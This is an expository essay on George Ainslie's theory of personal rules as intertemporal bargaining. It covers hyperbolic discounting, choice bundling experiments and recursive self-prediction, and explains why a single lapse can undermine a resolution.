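# Personal rules as intertemporal bargaining, and why one lapse can collapse them

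## Why people break resolutions they still endorse

A personal rule is a resolution that covers a whole class of similar choices and that only the person who made it enforces, such as writing every morning before breakfast or never drinking. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has worked since the 1970s on how such rules hold and why some collapse after one breach. He describes a person's motives at successive times as parties that partly cooperate and partly compete, a relation he calls intertemporal bargaining. On this view, someone who breaks a rule once learns something about what they will do next time, so a single drink can do much more harm than the alcohol itself does. The theory starts with the puzzle of why people need rules at all, since somebody who has decided that sobriety is better, and still thinks so, ought to be able simply to stay sober.

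In a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures (2002) quotes a passage from the journals of the novelist John Cheever, who wakes at three in the morning full of guilt and finds everything about drink disgusting. "And yet each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle," Cheever adds. He learned nothing new about whiskey between three o'clock and noon, and he had not changed his mind in any lasting way, since by his own account he had been writing the same complaint year after year.

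Psychologists and economists study this pattern as a choice between a smaller-sooner reward, such as the whiskey, and a larger-later one, such as a productive evening. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a kind of experiment in which an animal learns that one lever delivers a single food pellet at once and another delivers two pellets after three seconds. On some trials, it has to choose between the levers. By varying the amounts and the delays, experimenters can plot how much value a reward loses as the wait for it grows. The plot is called a discount curve, and its shape determines whether preferences stay the same as time passes.

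### Two discount curves and a compromise

The standard model in economics, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937, is exponential discounting. A delayed reward loses a fixed proportion of its remaining value for each unit of delay:

V = A × δ^D

Here V is the present value, A is the reward's value if received immediately, D is the delay, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 per day, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for each day of waiting, whether that day is tomorrow or next spring.

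Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls roughly in inverse proportion to delay. The usual formula comes from the psychologist James Mazur, who published it in 1987:

V = A/(1 + kD)

The constant k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, a reward keeps half its value when delayed by one day, a third when delayed by two days and an eleventh when delayed by ten. The first day of waiting removes half the value, while the eleventh removes only a twelfth of what remained after the tenth. Someone who discounts this way minds a wait much more if it starts now than if it starts in two weeks.

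If that person can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so they take the 60. Ten days earlier, the 60 is worth 60/11, about 5.5, and the 100, then eleven days off, is worth 100/12, about 8.3, so they prefer the 100. Their preference switches half a day before the 60 is due, when each reward is worth 40. This is called a preference reversal. The person moves from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one only because the sooner one has drawn near.

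An exponential discounter never reverses preference in this way. When both rewards come a day closer, their present values grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A very impatient exponential discounter, for whom value halves every day, chooses the 60 both ten days ahead and on the day, while a patient one chooses to wait for the 100 both times. The impatient one may be foolish, but neither has to guard against a later change of preference.

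Most behavioural economists use a compromise between the two curves. David Laibson proposed it in the 1990s, borrowing a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 for transfers between generations. In this quasi-hyperbolic or "beta-delta" form, an immediate reward counts in full and every delayed reward counts for β × δ^D of its immediate value, with β also below 1. Any delay reduces the reward's value once by the factor β, and the rest of the discounting is exponential. The different discounters value the same pair of rewards as follows.

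| Discounter | 60 now, or 100 in one day | 60 in ten days, or 100 in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 60 against 50: takes 60 | 5.5 against 8.3: prefers 100 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 60 against 50: takes 60 | 0.059 against 0.049: prefers 60 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 60 against 90: waits for 100 | 20.9 against 31.4: prefers 100 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 60 against 49.5: takes 60 | 27.1 against 44.8: prefers 100 |

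The quasi-hyperbolic discounter reverses too, but abruptly, when the 60 becomes available. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, a 2026 paper on credit contracts, derives the same reversals from an agent whose discounting varies at random, and the effect is stronger if the agent overestimates their future patience. So a reversal alone is not enough to identify the person's discount curve.

In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) criticizes economists for adopting the beta-delta form mainly because it keeps their mathematics tractable. He favors the pure hyperbola partly because of how it values distant rewards. He compares hyperbolic and exponential curves for a reward worth 10 units immediately and 1 unit at a delay of ten. At a delay of one, the reward is worth about 5.3 units on the hyperbolic curve and 7.9 on the exponential. At a delay of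 twenty, it is worth about 0.5 on the hyperbolic curve but only 0.1 on the exponential. The higher value at long delays becomes important when a person weighs a whole series of future rewards together.

### How the theory developed

Economists had remarked on impatience long before anyone drew such curves. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that "a future feeling is always less influential than a present one", and treated this as a defect of the mind. In 1956 Robert Strotz argued that people's discount curves are not exponential, so they have to plan against changes of preference that they can foresee. In *Specious Reward* (1975), Ainslie described Strotz as the only modern author to have analysed the problem in detail. He combined Strotz's idea with the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's finding that subjects divided their choices between two streams of reward in proportion to how frequent,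 large and immediate the rewards were. If value tracks immediacy in that way, a single delayed reward should lose value hyperbolically, and temporary preferences should be common. *Picoeconomics* (1992) sets out the theory at length, centring on the bargaining between successive motives. *Breakdown of Will* (2001) is a more readable summary of that book, with a great deal of new research and theory.

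### The evidence that people discount hyperbolically

When experimenters vary the delay and record the amounts at which subjects become indifferent between two rewards, hyperbolic curves generally fit the results better than exponential ones. Hyperbolic curves also fitted better in experiments Ainslie cites that used second-bid auctions, in which subjects gain nothing by misstating their preferences. People who judged public programmes with benefits up to a hundred years away produced a similar curve.

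Reversals are the more direct evidence. Pigeons switch from the larger-later to the smaller-sooner reward as the sooner one approaches, and so do people, over spans from days to decades. The pigeon results are useful because pigeons aren't guessing what the experimenter wants or following a cultural norm. Ainslie also has an informal version for lecture audiences, which Scott-Kakures repeats. When the choice is between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 that they cannot cash for three years, more than half the audience usually takes the $100. When the choice is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, virtually everyone takes the $200.

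Not everyone behaves like this, and Ainslie acknowledges that in some studies the choices of about half the adults fit exponential curves better. One study behind that estimate, *Mixture models of delay discounting and smoking behavior*, used a 27-item questionnaire with 1,205 current smokers, ex-smokers and people who had never smoked. A model that allowed both kinds of discounting at once fitted the data better than any single curve, and each kind accounted for roughly half of the participants' choices. The figure would be the same if most participants discounted in both ways, so it doesn't show that half of them discount exponentially.

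The smoking results weaken the case for tracing bad habits directly to hyperbolic discounting. Smokers in that sample discounted more steeply than people who had never smoked, but they were no more likely to discount hyperbolically. In *Risk Preferences, Time Preferences, and Smoking Behavior*, however, Harrison, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with real incentives on students at the University of Cape Town and found that those who smoked more heavily were more likely to discount hyperbolically. Both studies found smokers more impatient, but they differ on whether smokers are more prone to reversals, which is what matters for broken resolutions.

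Ainslie explains the exponential half by learning. Children and nonhuman animals discount hyperbolically, so he argues that the tendency is probably inborn and that adults who look exponential have presumably learned techniques to compensate for it. This is plausible, since people do learn to handle money. But it makes adult financial choices a poor test of the theory, because consistent choices can be attributed to those techniques. A proper test would follow the same people as they learned them.

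### Preference or miscalculation?

A newer challenge is that the hyperbolic pattern is real but may reflect the difficulty of valuing delayed rewards rather than people's preferences. People who find it hard to work out what $50 in twelve months is worth today may fall back on rough answers that respond too little to the length of the delay. These answers would trace a hyperbola even if people's preferences were perfectly exponential.

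Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Time*, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2025. They gave 500 people two matching sets of problems. In one set, participants valued delayed payments. In the other, they valued immediate payments that shrank in steps, such as $50 "shrunk" by 4% twelve times. With no delay, time preference plays no role, and each problem has a correct answer, in this case about $30.60. Participants still made errors in the hyperbolic pattern, undervaluing payments that shrank a few times and overvaluing those that shrank many times. With real delays, the annual rate of impatience implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. Without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for each equivalent twelve steps, or 86% as much. Participants' valuations in the two sets were also correlated, at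 0.34.

Further experiments gave similar results. The economists asked another 645 people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the questions. When people were confident and answered consistently, their impatience declined only a tenth as much as it did in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors produce at least 90% of the effect. Choices became even more hyperbolic when the economists wrote the amounts or the dates as small arithmetic problems and set a 25-second limit. These choices were hypothetical, but a version with real food-delivery vouchers showed the same link between doubt and hyperbolic choice.

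That casts serious doubt on the measured curve but much less on the reversal. Some of the problems kept the length of the wait constant and changed when it started. A participant might compare a payment today with one in six months, and then one in six months with one in twelve. Since the wait is equally long in both questions, a general insensitivity to its length cannot explain a difference between the answers. Participants were still more patient when both payments lay in the future, by about three to four percentage points of annual impatience. The problems without delay showed the opposite shift. Participants' doubt about their answers made no difference to the effect, and the added arithmetic did not strengthen it; if anything, the effect was weaker in the harder problems. So people do want money more when it is immediate. This preference is not a miscalculation, but it is far smaller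 than the shape of the curve had suggested.

The theory of personal rules first needs temptations to grow as they come near, and this result leaves that intact. The curve's steep bow and long tail are in more doubt, and Ainslie relies on the tail to explain the benefit of choosing in series. However, these experiments used on-screen choices about money and vouchers. Pigeons choosing between grain now and grain later don't calculate compound interest, and Cheever at noon was not comparing prices. Enke and colleagues suspect that similar errors affect choices about consumption, but they leave that to new experiments. *Financial Literacy and the Functional Shape of Subjective Time Deformation* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that departures from the exponential model are not mere decision errors or signs of irrationality, and that a link between financial literacy and patience would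 not show that the literate are more rational. This argument is a caution about interpreting the data, and the experiments with shrinking payments are stronger evidence, at least for choices about money.

### Appetite as the culprit

Many people would instead explain what Cheever did at noon as the result of a craving. George Loewenstein gave this idea its modern form in 1996, arguing that "visceral" states such as hunger, craving and anger push people towards whatever satisfies those states soonest. The idea has decent support. People choose smaller, sooner rewards more often when they are emotionally aroused, and some brain-imaging studies reported that valuation areas that humans share with other animals respond only to imminent rewards, while prefrontal areas respond to rewards at any delay. The idea also fits the beta-delta formula, in which the extra weight on immediate rewards can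 represent the onset of appetite.

Ainslie accepts that arousal contributes to some impulses but denies that it is the general cause. People put off dull paperwork without feeling any craving. They also buy houses against their better judgement or fail for years to pay into a pension, and no craving lasts that long. In an experiment he published with Varda Haendel in 1983, participants who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. A cheque due in a year excites no one, yet the smaller sum was more appealing when it was one year away than when it was four. He adds that people often arouse themselves by dwelling on a drink or finding a loophole that permits it, so the craving may be as much an effect of giving in as a cause.

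Scott-Kakures doubts that preference reversal is what philosophers mean by weakness of will, and questions whether the hyperbolic curve explains weakness of will or only describes it. The classic weak-willed person reaches for the bottle while judging, at that moment, that leaving it alone would be better, whereas in a preference reversal the person's ranking of the two options temporarily changes. The distinction is fair, but a temporary change in preference is enough to explain most broken resolutions. A person can sincerely endorse a resolution the night before and the morning after, and still want something else more for an hour in between.

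### Ulysses at the mast, and rules without a mast

Someone who foresees a preference reversal can act before it happens. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and knew that he would want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The philosopher Jon Elster made this scene a standard example of outside commitment, in which a person removes the tempting option in advance or makes it less attractive. In Ainslie's early work, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to spare them a later choice between a small immediate helping of food and a larger delayed one. Shoppers buy tempting foods in small packets although large ones are much cheaper by weight, and students set themselves binding deadlines for term papers. An exponential discounter would have no reason to do any of this, so these habits are further evidence that people expect their preferences to reverse.

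Outside commitment works, but it is clumsy. Scott-Kakures describes a smoker who tells everyone he knows that he is quitting, so that a relapse would humiliate him publicly. He then finds himself taking long drives alone in the country, where nobody would see him smoke. Outside commitment is also often unavailable, because most of the temptations in an ordinary week arise with nobody there to restrain the person and no way to block the temptation in advance.

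Someone with a personal rule against drinking can still drink at any moment, without permission or penalty, and may well want to when the bottle is close. People have other internal tactics, such as keeping their attention off the temptation or heading off the mood that goes with it. Ainslie is interested in the harder case, in which someone pays full attention to the drink, weighs it fairly, and still declines. He proposes that this person weighs a whole series of similar choices together and treats today's choice as a precedent for the rest. Scott-Kakures observes that even at noon, Cheever probably preferred a future of abstaining to a future of drinking. The problem is that at noon he wanted most of all to have a drink then and abstain afterwards.

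## Why choosing a whole series favours patience

Suppose a choice between 60 now and 100 tomorrow recurs every five days. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 who decides each time the choice arises will always take the 60, because 100 tomorrow is worth only 50 to them now. Now suppose the same person must settle the next five choices today, taking either the 60 every time or the 100 every time. Ainslie calls weighing a series of similar choices together "bundling", and argues that it makes people more patient even though the rewards, the delays and the person's discount rate stay the same.

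The table gives the value, today, of every reward in the series.

| Choice comes up in | The 60 is worth | The 100, a day later, is worth | Lead of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 60.00 | 50.00 | −10.00 |
| 5 days | 10.00 | 14.29 | +4.29 |
| 10 days | 5.45 | 8.33 | +2.88 |
| 15 days | 3.75 | 5.88 | +2.13 |
| 20 days | 2.86 | 4.55 | +1.69 |
| All five | 82.06 | 83.05 | +0.99 |

The larger rewards win by a small margin. The extra day of waiting halves the value of the first 100, because that wait starts now. It reduces the value of the last 100 by less than a twentieth, since a person already waiting twenty days hardly minds one more. So the later pairs all favour the 100, and together they make up for the 10 units by which the first 100 loses today.

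The result depends on how many choices the person counts and how often they come. With four choices, the 60s are still worth more, by 79.2 to 78.5, but with ten, the 100s are worth more, by 97.1 to 90.7. If the choice came every ten days instead of every five, the person would have to count twelve choices for the 100s to be worth more. If it came once a year, a lifetime of choices would not be enough for this person. Bundling should therefore help much more with a daily drink than with an annual splurge.

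### Why exponential sums never cross

For an exponential discounter, five more days of delay multiply both values in a pair by δ^5. The two series are then worth:

60 × (1 + δ^5 + δ^10 + …) and 100 × δ × (1 + δ^5 + δ^10 + …)

The brackets are identical, so comparing the two series is the same as comparing 60 with 100 × δ, which is today's choice. With δ = 0.5, five choices give 61.9 against 51.6, the same six-to-five ratio as 60 against 50. With δ = 0.9, they give 136 against 204, the same ratio as 60 against 90. Thinking in series therefore doesn't change an exponential discounter's choice, so finding that people become more patient when they choose in series is evidence against purely exponential discounting.

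The bundling effect is weaker evidence for the pure hyperbola over the quasi-hyperbolic form, which applies a one-off cut β to any delayed reward. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter from the earlier comparison, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, takes the smaller reward today because it is worth 60 and the larger one is worth 49.5. In the next pair, the smaller reward is worth 28.5 and the larger 47.1, so over two choices the larger rewards lead by 96.6 to 88.5. On these figures, bundling works faster than for the hyperbolic discounter.

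Ainslie objects that a δ of 0.99 assumes the patience that a theory of self-control ought to explain. Children and animals start out discounting steeply. For someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.7, a delayed reward loses 30% of its value with every further day. This person still prefers the 100 in advance and the 60 on the day, when the temptation is slight, at 60 against 56. But all the later choices together add only 1.6 to the side of the 100s, however long the series, which is too little to close the gap of 4.

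A pure hyperbola has no such ceiling. Ainslie takes the 10-unit reward from his comparison of the two curves, worth 1 unit at a delay of ten on either, and repeats it every ten time units. Four rewards are worth 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one. Ten are still worth 1.11 on the exponential curve, where the total never reaches 1.2, but 3.08 on the hyperbolic one, where it keeps rising slowly as the series lengthens. The long tail matters so much to Ainslie because it lets someone who is steeply impatient about each single reward still find a strong motive for patience in a whole series. He thinks adults acquire their more banker-like preferences largely this way.

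He goes too far in suggesting that the quasi-hyperbolic form practically contradicts bundling, since an adult who barely discounts beyond the first day would bundle very well. The distinction is still useful, given the doubts that Enke and colleagues raised about the curve's tail. If that tail is mostly miscalculation, bundling could still work for ordinary adults who overvalue the present, but Ainslie's account of how an impatient child becomes a patient adult would be harder to defend.

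All these calculations assume that people value a series by adding up the discounted values of its parts. Ainslie cites experiments by Mazur and by the psychologist Kris Kirby to support this assumption.

### The plan that beats both

A third plan, the one Cheever had at noon, is to take the 60 today and the 100 on every later occasion. In the running example, this is worth 60 + 33.05, or about 93, compared with 83 for steady patience. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who modelled procrastination around 2000, expected people to reason this way. Ainslie accepts that this is an obvious hitch. Asking oneself "if not now, when?" doesn't remove it, because a tempted person can usually answer "next week, when conditions will be different".

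The advantage of the series therefore matters only if today's choice and the later ones are tied together. In many experiments the experimenter ties them together, so the third plan is unavailable. These experiments test the arithmetic, but not whether people tie the choices together on their own, a question on which there is less evidence.

### When the experimenter ties the choices together

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) tested this arithmetic in *Building blocks of self-control* by giving eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered sugar water immediately, in an amount that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 daily sessions, each press produced one reward. In the other half, each press produced the chosen reward three times in a row, with the same delay each time, before the levers came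 back.

When the immediate amount was very small or very large, the rats strongly preferred one option in both kinds of session. At 50, 75 and 100 microlitres, where the choice was closer, they took the delayed reward noticeably more often when one press determined three rewards. The effect was strong in the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and weaker but still significant in the second (p = 0.03). In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, a law review article from the same year, Ainslie and Monterosso add that all eight rats tolerated more delay in the bundled sessions. Since rats show the effect, it does not depend on culture, a wish to impress the experimenter, or reasoning about one's own character. But a rat that had chosen the delayed rewards could not switch before the second one.

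Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had already tried something similar with college students, in experiments published in 2001. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes the version with money. A computerised auction first found a pair of sums that produced a preference reversal for each student. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in ten. The experimenters then presented the same choice as one of five, spaced ten days apart. (Ainslie and Monterosso give the spacing as a week.) In the imposed-link group, students had to choose once for the whole series, and 84% of them switched to the larger, later sums. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza instead of money.

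Five payments add up to more money than one, which makes that 84% harder to interpret. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so some of the students may have been responding to the size of the total. Stein and Madden (2021) removed this problem by holding the totals constant in *Choice bundling, unpacked*. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 after a delay, and adjusted the delay until the two options were about equally attractive. In other rounds they split the same totals into three or nine instalments, and a single choice applied to all of them.

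On average, participants would wait 266 days for the larger amount when it was a single payment. This rose to 443 days for each payment when there were three instalments, and to 715 when there were nine. For someone whose limit is 266 days for a single payment, the hyperbolic sums predict similar limits, of about 410 and 650 days. Stein and Madden calculated a prediction for each participant and found no significant difference on average between predicted and actual waits, but individuals varied too widely for them to conclude that the two were equivalent. The money was hypothetical, and the longest waits offered in the nine-instalment round were longer than any participant would live, though few people's choices came close to them.

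The effect also appears with losses, which matters because the delayed consequences of smoking or drinking are usually harmful. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a 2022 study of 302 cigarette smokers, found that bundling led participants to give more weight to both delayed gains and delayed losses, with a larger increase for losses.

### When the choices stay free

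Nobody imposes the link on a person with a resolution. Kirby and Guastello's other two groups were closer to that position. Students in the free group knew that the same choice would come up five times and that they could answer differently each time. On the first choice, 33% of them switched to the larger, later sum. Students in the suggested-link group had the same freedom, but the experimenters told them that their first choice was the best sign of what they would choose on the other occasions, and 46% switched.

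Bénabou and Tirole take the 33% as support for the idea that people treat present choices as predictors of later ones. They don't count the 84% in the imposed group as support, since those students had no later choices to predict. The difference between 33% and 46% was not statistically significant in a sample of that size, so the money experiment doesn't establish that the suggestion added anything. According to Stein and Madden, the suggestion did have a significant effect on choices of pizza. The 33% is also hard to interpret because the auction had looked for the smallest immediate sum that each student would still take rather than wait. Every student therefore started close to switching, and some would probably have switched simply because their preferences wavered.

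Suggesting a link between choices seems to have worked better on people with a habit. In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues compared 30 regular smokers with 30 non-smokers. Participants chose between a smaller sum in one day and a larger one in ten days, and faced the choice four times at two-week intervals. The smokers became more patient when they had to decide for the whole series at once, and also when the experimenters merely suggested that the present choice was the best guide to later ones. Neither step made the non-smokers more patient. Ainslie reads this as a sign that the non-smokers were already thinking in series and so had less to gain, which would fit the theory. But the experiment didn't measure how anyone was thinking, and the groups were small, with 30 smokers split across three conditions.

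*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, classes three of its four bundling experiments as successes. It groups experiments that imposed a link between choices with those that suggested one, so the count provides little evidence about free choice.

The harshest criticism of the human experiments comes from Ainslie himself, writing with Harrison and colleagues (2018). *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* argues that neither Kirby and Guastello nor Hofmeyr and colleagues had clearly observed bundling in people. Telling participants that their present choice predicts their later ones reveals the hypothesis, and they may go along with it. Hofmeyr's team based its offers on participants' earlier answers, which can give people a reason to misreport what they want. Kirby and Guastello promised their students further choices but never asked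 for them, although Bénabou and Tirole describe the promise as truthful. On this stricter view, an imposed link between choices is not evidence of bundling.

Their own experiment used real money and involved 230 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 70 decisions between a smaller sum, from $10 to $300, and a larger one 28 days later. A die selected one decision that might be paid. In some sessions, students made single choices, with the smaller sum due that day, the next day or in 35 days. In others, they saw two or three choices side by side, 35 days apart, and either had to choose the same option each time or could mix freely.

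In the single-choice sessions, students tended to be more patient when both payments were further off, as a hyperbolic curve predicts. When free to mix, they should therefore have taken the smaller sum today and the larger one next month, but they mostly didn't. Their answers for today and for 35 days later followed almost the same pattern. When Ainslie and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for both hyperbolic and exponential discounting, the share of choices that looked exponential rose from 29.5% in the single-choice sessions to 73.7% in the bundled ones. That share was also higher with three choices than with two.

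This is the best evidence so far that people pass up the third plan when it is open to them, but it is better evidence of consistency than of patience. A student can be consistent by taking the smaller sum both times, and if anything the estimated discount rates rose in the bundled sessions, though not significantly. The case for greater patience is indirect. Over all the sessions, the exponential choices implied a discount rate of 64% a year, while the hyperbolic ones implied far higher rates over short waits, so a shift from hyperbolic to exponential choices should make people more willing to wait 28 days. The answers may also have matched simply because students saw two identical pairs of sums on one line of a screen and clicked the same option twice.

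Seeing a series of choices ahead could even make people less patient. Some consumer psychologists have proposed that people who think of today's breakfast as one of several will more readily choose the tasty, unhealthy option, because they can eat well on other mornings. This is the third plan again. It was less useful to the Georgia State students than it is to a dieter, because they made all their choices in one sitting. A student who chose the larger sum for next month could not change that choice when the month came, whereas a dieter has to choose again every morning.

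## How one choice comes to stand for all later ones

A dieter who chooses again every morning can always plan to indulge today and start the diet tomorrow. In the running example, this plan beats steady patience by 10 however long the series is, because it also yields the later 100s. The plan loses its appeal only if the person stops believing they will follow through.

Ainslie's explanation is that people judge such plans by their own record of keeping them. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* gives the example of a smoker who has intended to quit "soon" for the past five years. That intention is no longer credible, and a future without cigarettes is worth little now to someone who doesn't expect it. Today's choice is the newest entry in that record and often the most informative, so the person treats it as a precedent, or what Ainslie calls a "test case", for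 later choices. *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) applies this to a dieter offered a piece of chocolate. The chocolate would cause no detectable weight gain, but after eating it the dieter would no longer expect to stick to the diet.

### How strong the link has to be

To keep the sums simple, suppose that after today the person will either take the 100 on every later occasion or take the 60 on every later occasion. With five choices in the series, the four possible combinations have these values today:

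| | Later choices: always the 100 | Later choices: always the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Today: the 100 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Today: the 60 | 93.0 | 82.1 |

In either column, taking the 60 today is worth 10 more. That is the temptation. In either row, being patient later is worth 11.0 more, and S can stand for this extra value of the later larger rewards. Let p be the chance, in the person's own estimation, that they will keep the rule later if they keep it today, and q the chance that they will keep it later if they break it today. The two options are then worth:

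Keep the rule today: 72.1 + p × S

Break the rule today: 82.1 + q × S

Keeping the rule is at least as good when:

(p − q) × S ≥ 10

The left-hand side is the person's stake in the rule, the future benefit they would expect to lose by breaking it now. With five choices, the gap between p and q must reach 0.91, so the person must think that one breach would turn near-certain patience into near-certain indulgence. With ten choices, S rises to 16.3 and a gap of 0.61 is enough. With twenty, S is 21.8 and the gap needed is 0.46. The stake keeps growing as the series gets longer because the hyperbolic curve has a long tail.

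The condition does not require later choices to all go the same way. Because the values add up, it is the same if p and q are the separate chances of keeping the rule on each later occasion. The assumption that today's choice affects distant occasions as much as near ones matters more. Someone who expects a breach to spoil only the next two occasions would lose at most 7.2 from it, less than the 10 they gain. A person who is confident of starting afresh in a fortnight may therefore break the rule today.

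The series must also have no known end. If there were exactly five choices, only three would remain after the second, and S would then be 9.3. Even if the person were certain that the second choice would decide the later ones, S could not outweigh a temptation of 10. The person would therefore break the rule at the second choice, and could foresee this at the first. Most real temptations don't have this problem because nobody knows which drink or cigarette will be the last one available.

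### A forecast that changes the conduct it forecasts

The person's choice today depends on p and q, which depend on what the person has chosen before. Ainslie calls this loop recursive self-prediction. Someone with ten choices in view who puts p at 0.9 and q at 0.2 has a stake of 0.7 × 16.3, or 11.4, so they keep the rule, which gives them more reason to think they will keep it next time. Someone else with the same tastes and discount rate has failed so often that they put p at only 0.4. Even if they are sure that a breach would finish the rule (q = 0), their stake is only 6.5, so they take the 60, which confirms their low expectations of themselves.

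Both forecasts are accurate and partly self-fulfilling. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum post about Ainslie's theory, concludes that only two patterns are stable for a problem drinker who wants to stop. The drinker can give up alcohol for good, or give in every time and at least avoid the misery of hopeless attempts to quit. The post also describes how a lapse can be unusually informative. Someone who drinks again in early January, despite the natural fresh start of the new year, has little reason to expect success on an ordinary Tuesday.

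The arithmetic also suggests that a rule can fail in two opposite ways. Since q cannot be less than 0 or p more than 1, a gap of 0.61 requires p to be at least 0.61 and q to be at most 0.39. For people who despair of keeping the rule, p is too low, and for people who are sure they could resume it after a breach, q is too high. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* cites studies of addiction and gambling in which both too little and too much confidence were associated with later failures of self-control. Those findings fit the arithmetic, but people with severe addictions have good reason to doubt themselves, so their low confidence may only reflect how hard their problem is.

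The loop can also run within a single decision. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, describes a dieter at a buffet. Most people decide how much food to take based on how hungry they are and how long it is until the next meal. The dieter also has to judge whether a plateful looks like a lapse, and the prospect of lapsing may itself make them hungrier. A recovering alcoholic may notice that they are putting off an unrelated chore, conclude that their will is weaker than they thought, and become less sure of staying sober. Because small signs like these can shift large motives, people often cannot predict what they will do from the size of the temptation alone. Ainslie thinks this unpredictability is much of what people mean when they say their will is free.

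### A prisoner's dilemma without retaliation

The four values in the table are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates and worst by cooperating while the other defects, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here the players are the same person at different times. Today's self most prefers indulging while later selves abstain (93.0), followed by all selves abstaining (83.0), all selves indulging (82.1), and abstaining alone (72.1). Tomorrow's self will rank its own options the same way. Ainslie calls this relationship limited warfare, like that of a couple who both want to save money but would each like to exempt a favourite project.

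In a single round of the game, a player always does better by defecting. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation because each knows that the other may retaliate. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that a person's successive selves cannot retaliate against each other. Tomorrow's self cannot punish today's, because today's self will already have had its drink and be gone, and tomorrow's self would gain nothing from trying.

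Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, replies with a game for a lecture audience. He goes along the rows, and each person says "cooperate" or "defect". Each "cooperate" earns everybody in the room ten cents, while each "defect" earns a dollar for only the person who says it. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played, and Ainslie asks the players to care only about their own winnings.

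Nobody plays twice, so nobody can gain by punishing an earlier player. But players can use the choices already made to predict what later players are likely to do. If most have cooperated so far, a player who takes the dollar may end a run of cooperation that would have kept paying her. She may as well take it if most have defected, because cooperating once is unlikely to change what later players do. Cooperating costs her 90 cents. With thirty people still to play, their cooperation could bring her up to $3, so she gains on average if cooperating raises each later player's chance of cooperating by more than 0.3. The same condition applies to personal rules, with different numbers.

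Bratman is right that nobody retaliates, but the condition never included a penalty. The prospect of losing confidence in the rule deters a breach, and Ainslie says explicitly that a lapse does its damage through this realistic loss of confidence, not through any decision to punish oneself. This makes the deterrent less dependable than a partner's revenge. A wronged partner may be determined to retaliate, whereas tomorrow's self has no grievance and will give in only if it too has lost faith in the rule. If it finds a reason to disregard yesterday's lapse, it can start following the rule again.

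Experiments with real players provide limited support. When Ainslie tried the lecture game, players told him afterwards that they had been thinking about how they looked to the room, which probably mattered more to them than the money. John Monterosso and colleagues (2002) used an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, which *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* presents as a model of a lapse. When players who had been cooperating received a single false report that their partner had defected, defections rose and stayed high for many rounds. A false report of cooperation, given to players stuck in mutual defection, had no significant effect beyond the next round. Trust between these players was much easier to destroy than to restore, and personal rules may be fragile in the same way. But each player faced a partner they could punish, so the result doesn't answer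 Bratman's objection.

### The smoker and the angel

Monterosso also devised a thought experiment that removes the link between today's choice and later ones. A smoker trying to quit has a strong urge for a cigarette. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. In a second version, the angel tells her that after today she will never smoke again, whatever she does now. Refusing still seems pointless, since one more cigarette will do her almost no harm. When Ainslie asked lecture audiences whether the smoker had any incentive to refuse, they answered with a loud "no" in both cases.

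In the condition, the angel has made p equal to q. Both are 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, so the stake is zero and any temptation is enough to make the smoker indulge. The table gives the same result, because the angel has told her which column she is in, and indulging is better than abstaining within each column. She has a reason to abstain only while her later choices are undecided and seem to depend on what she does now.

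Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that the cigarette must matter as a precedent, because its importance cannot lie in any physical effect on her later choices. This conclusion is too strong, because the angel settles the future and so cancels any physical effects as well as the effect of precedent. If the smoker had been abstaining only because nicotine would revive her craving and make tomorrow harder, she would light up just as readily on the angel's word. The thought experiment gives good reason to think that people resist for the sake of their later choices, but it cannot establish how today's choice affects those later choices.

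A different promise would better isolate the effect of precedent. The angel could guarantee that this cigarette will leave no trace in the smoker's body or habits, without telling her anything about the future. Many people trying to quit would probably still hesitate, mainly because of what they would learn about themselves by smoking it.

### Evidence or cause?

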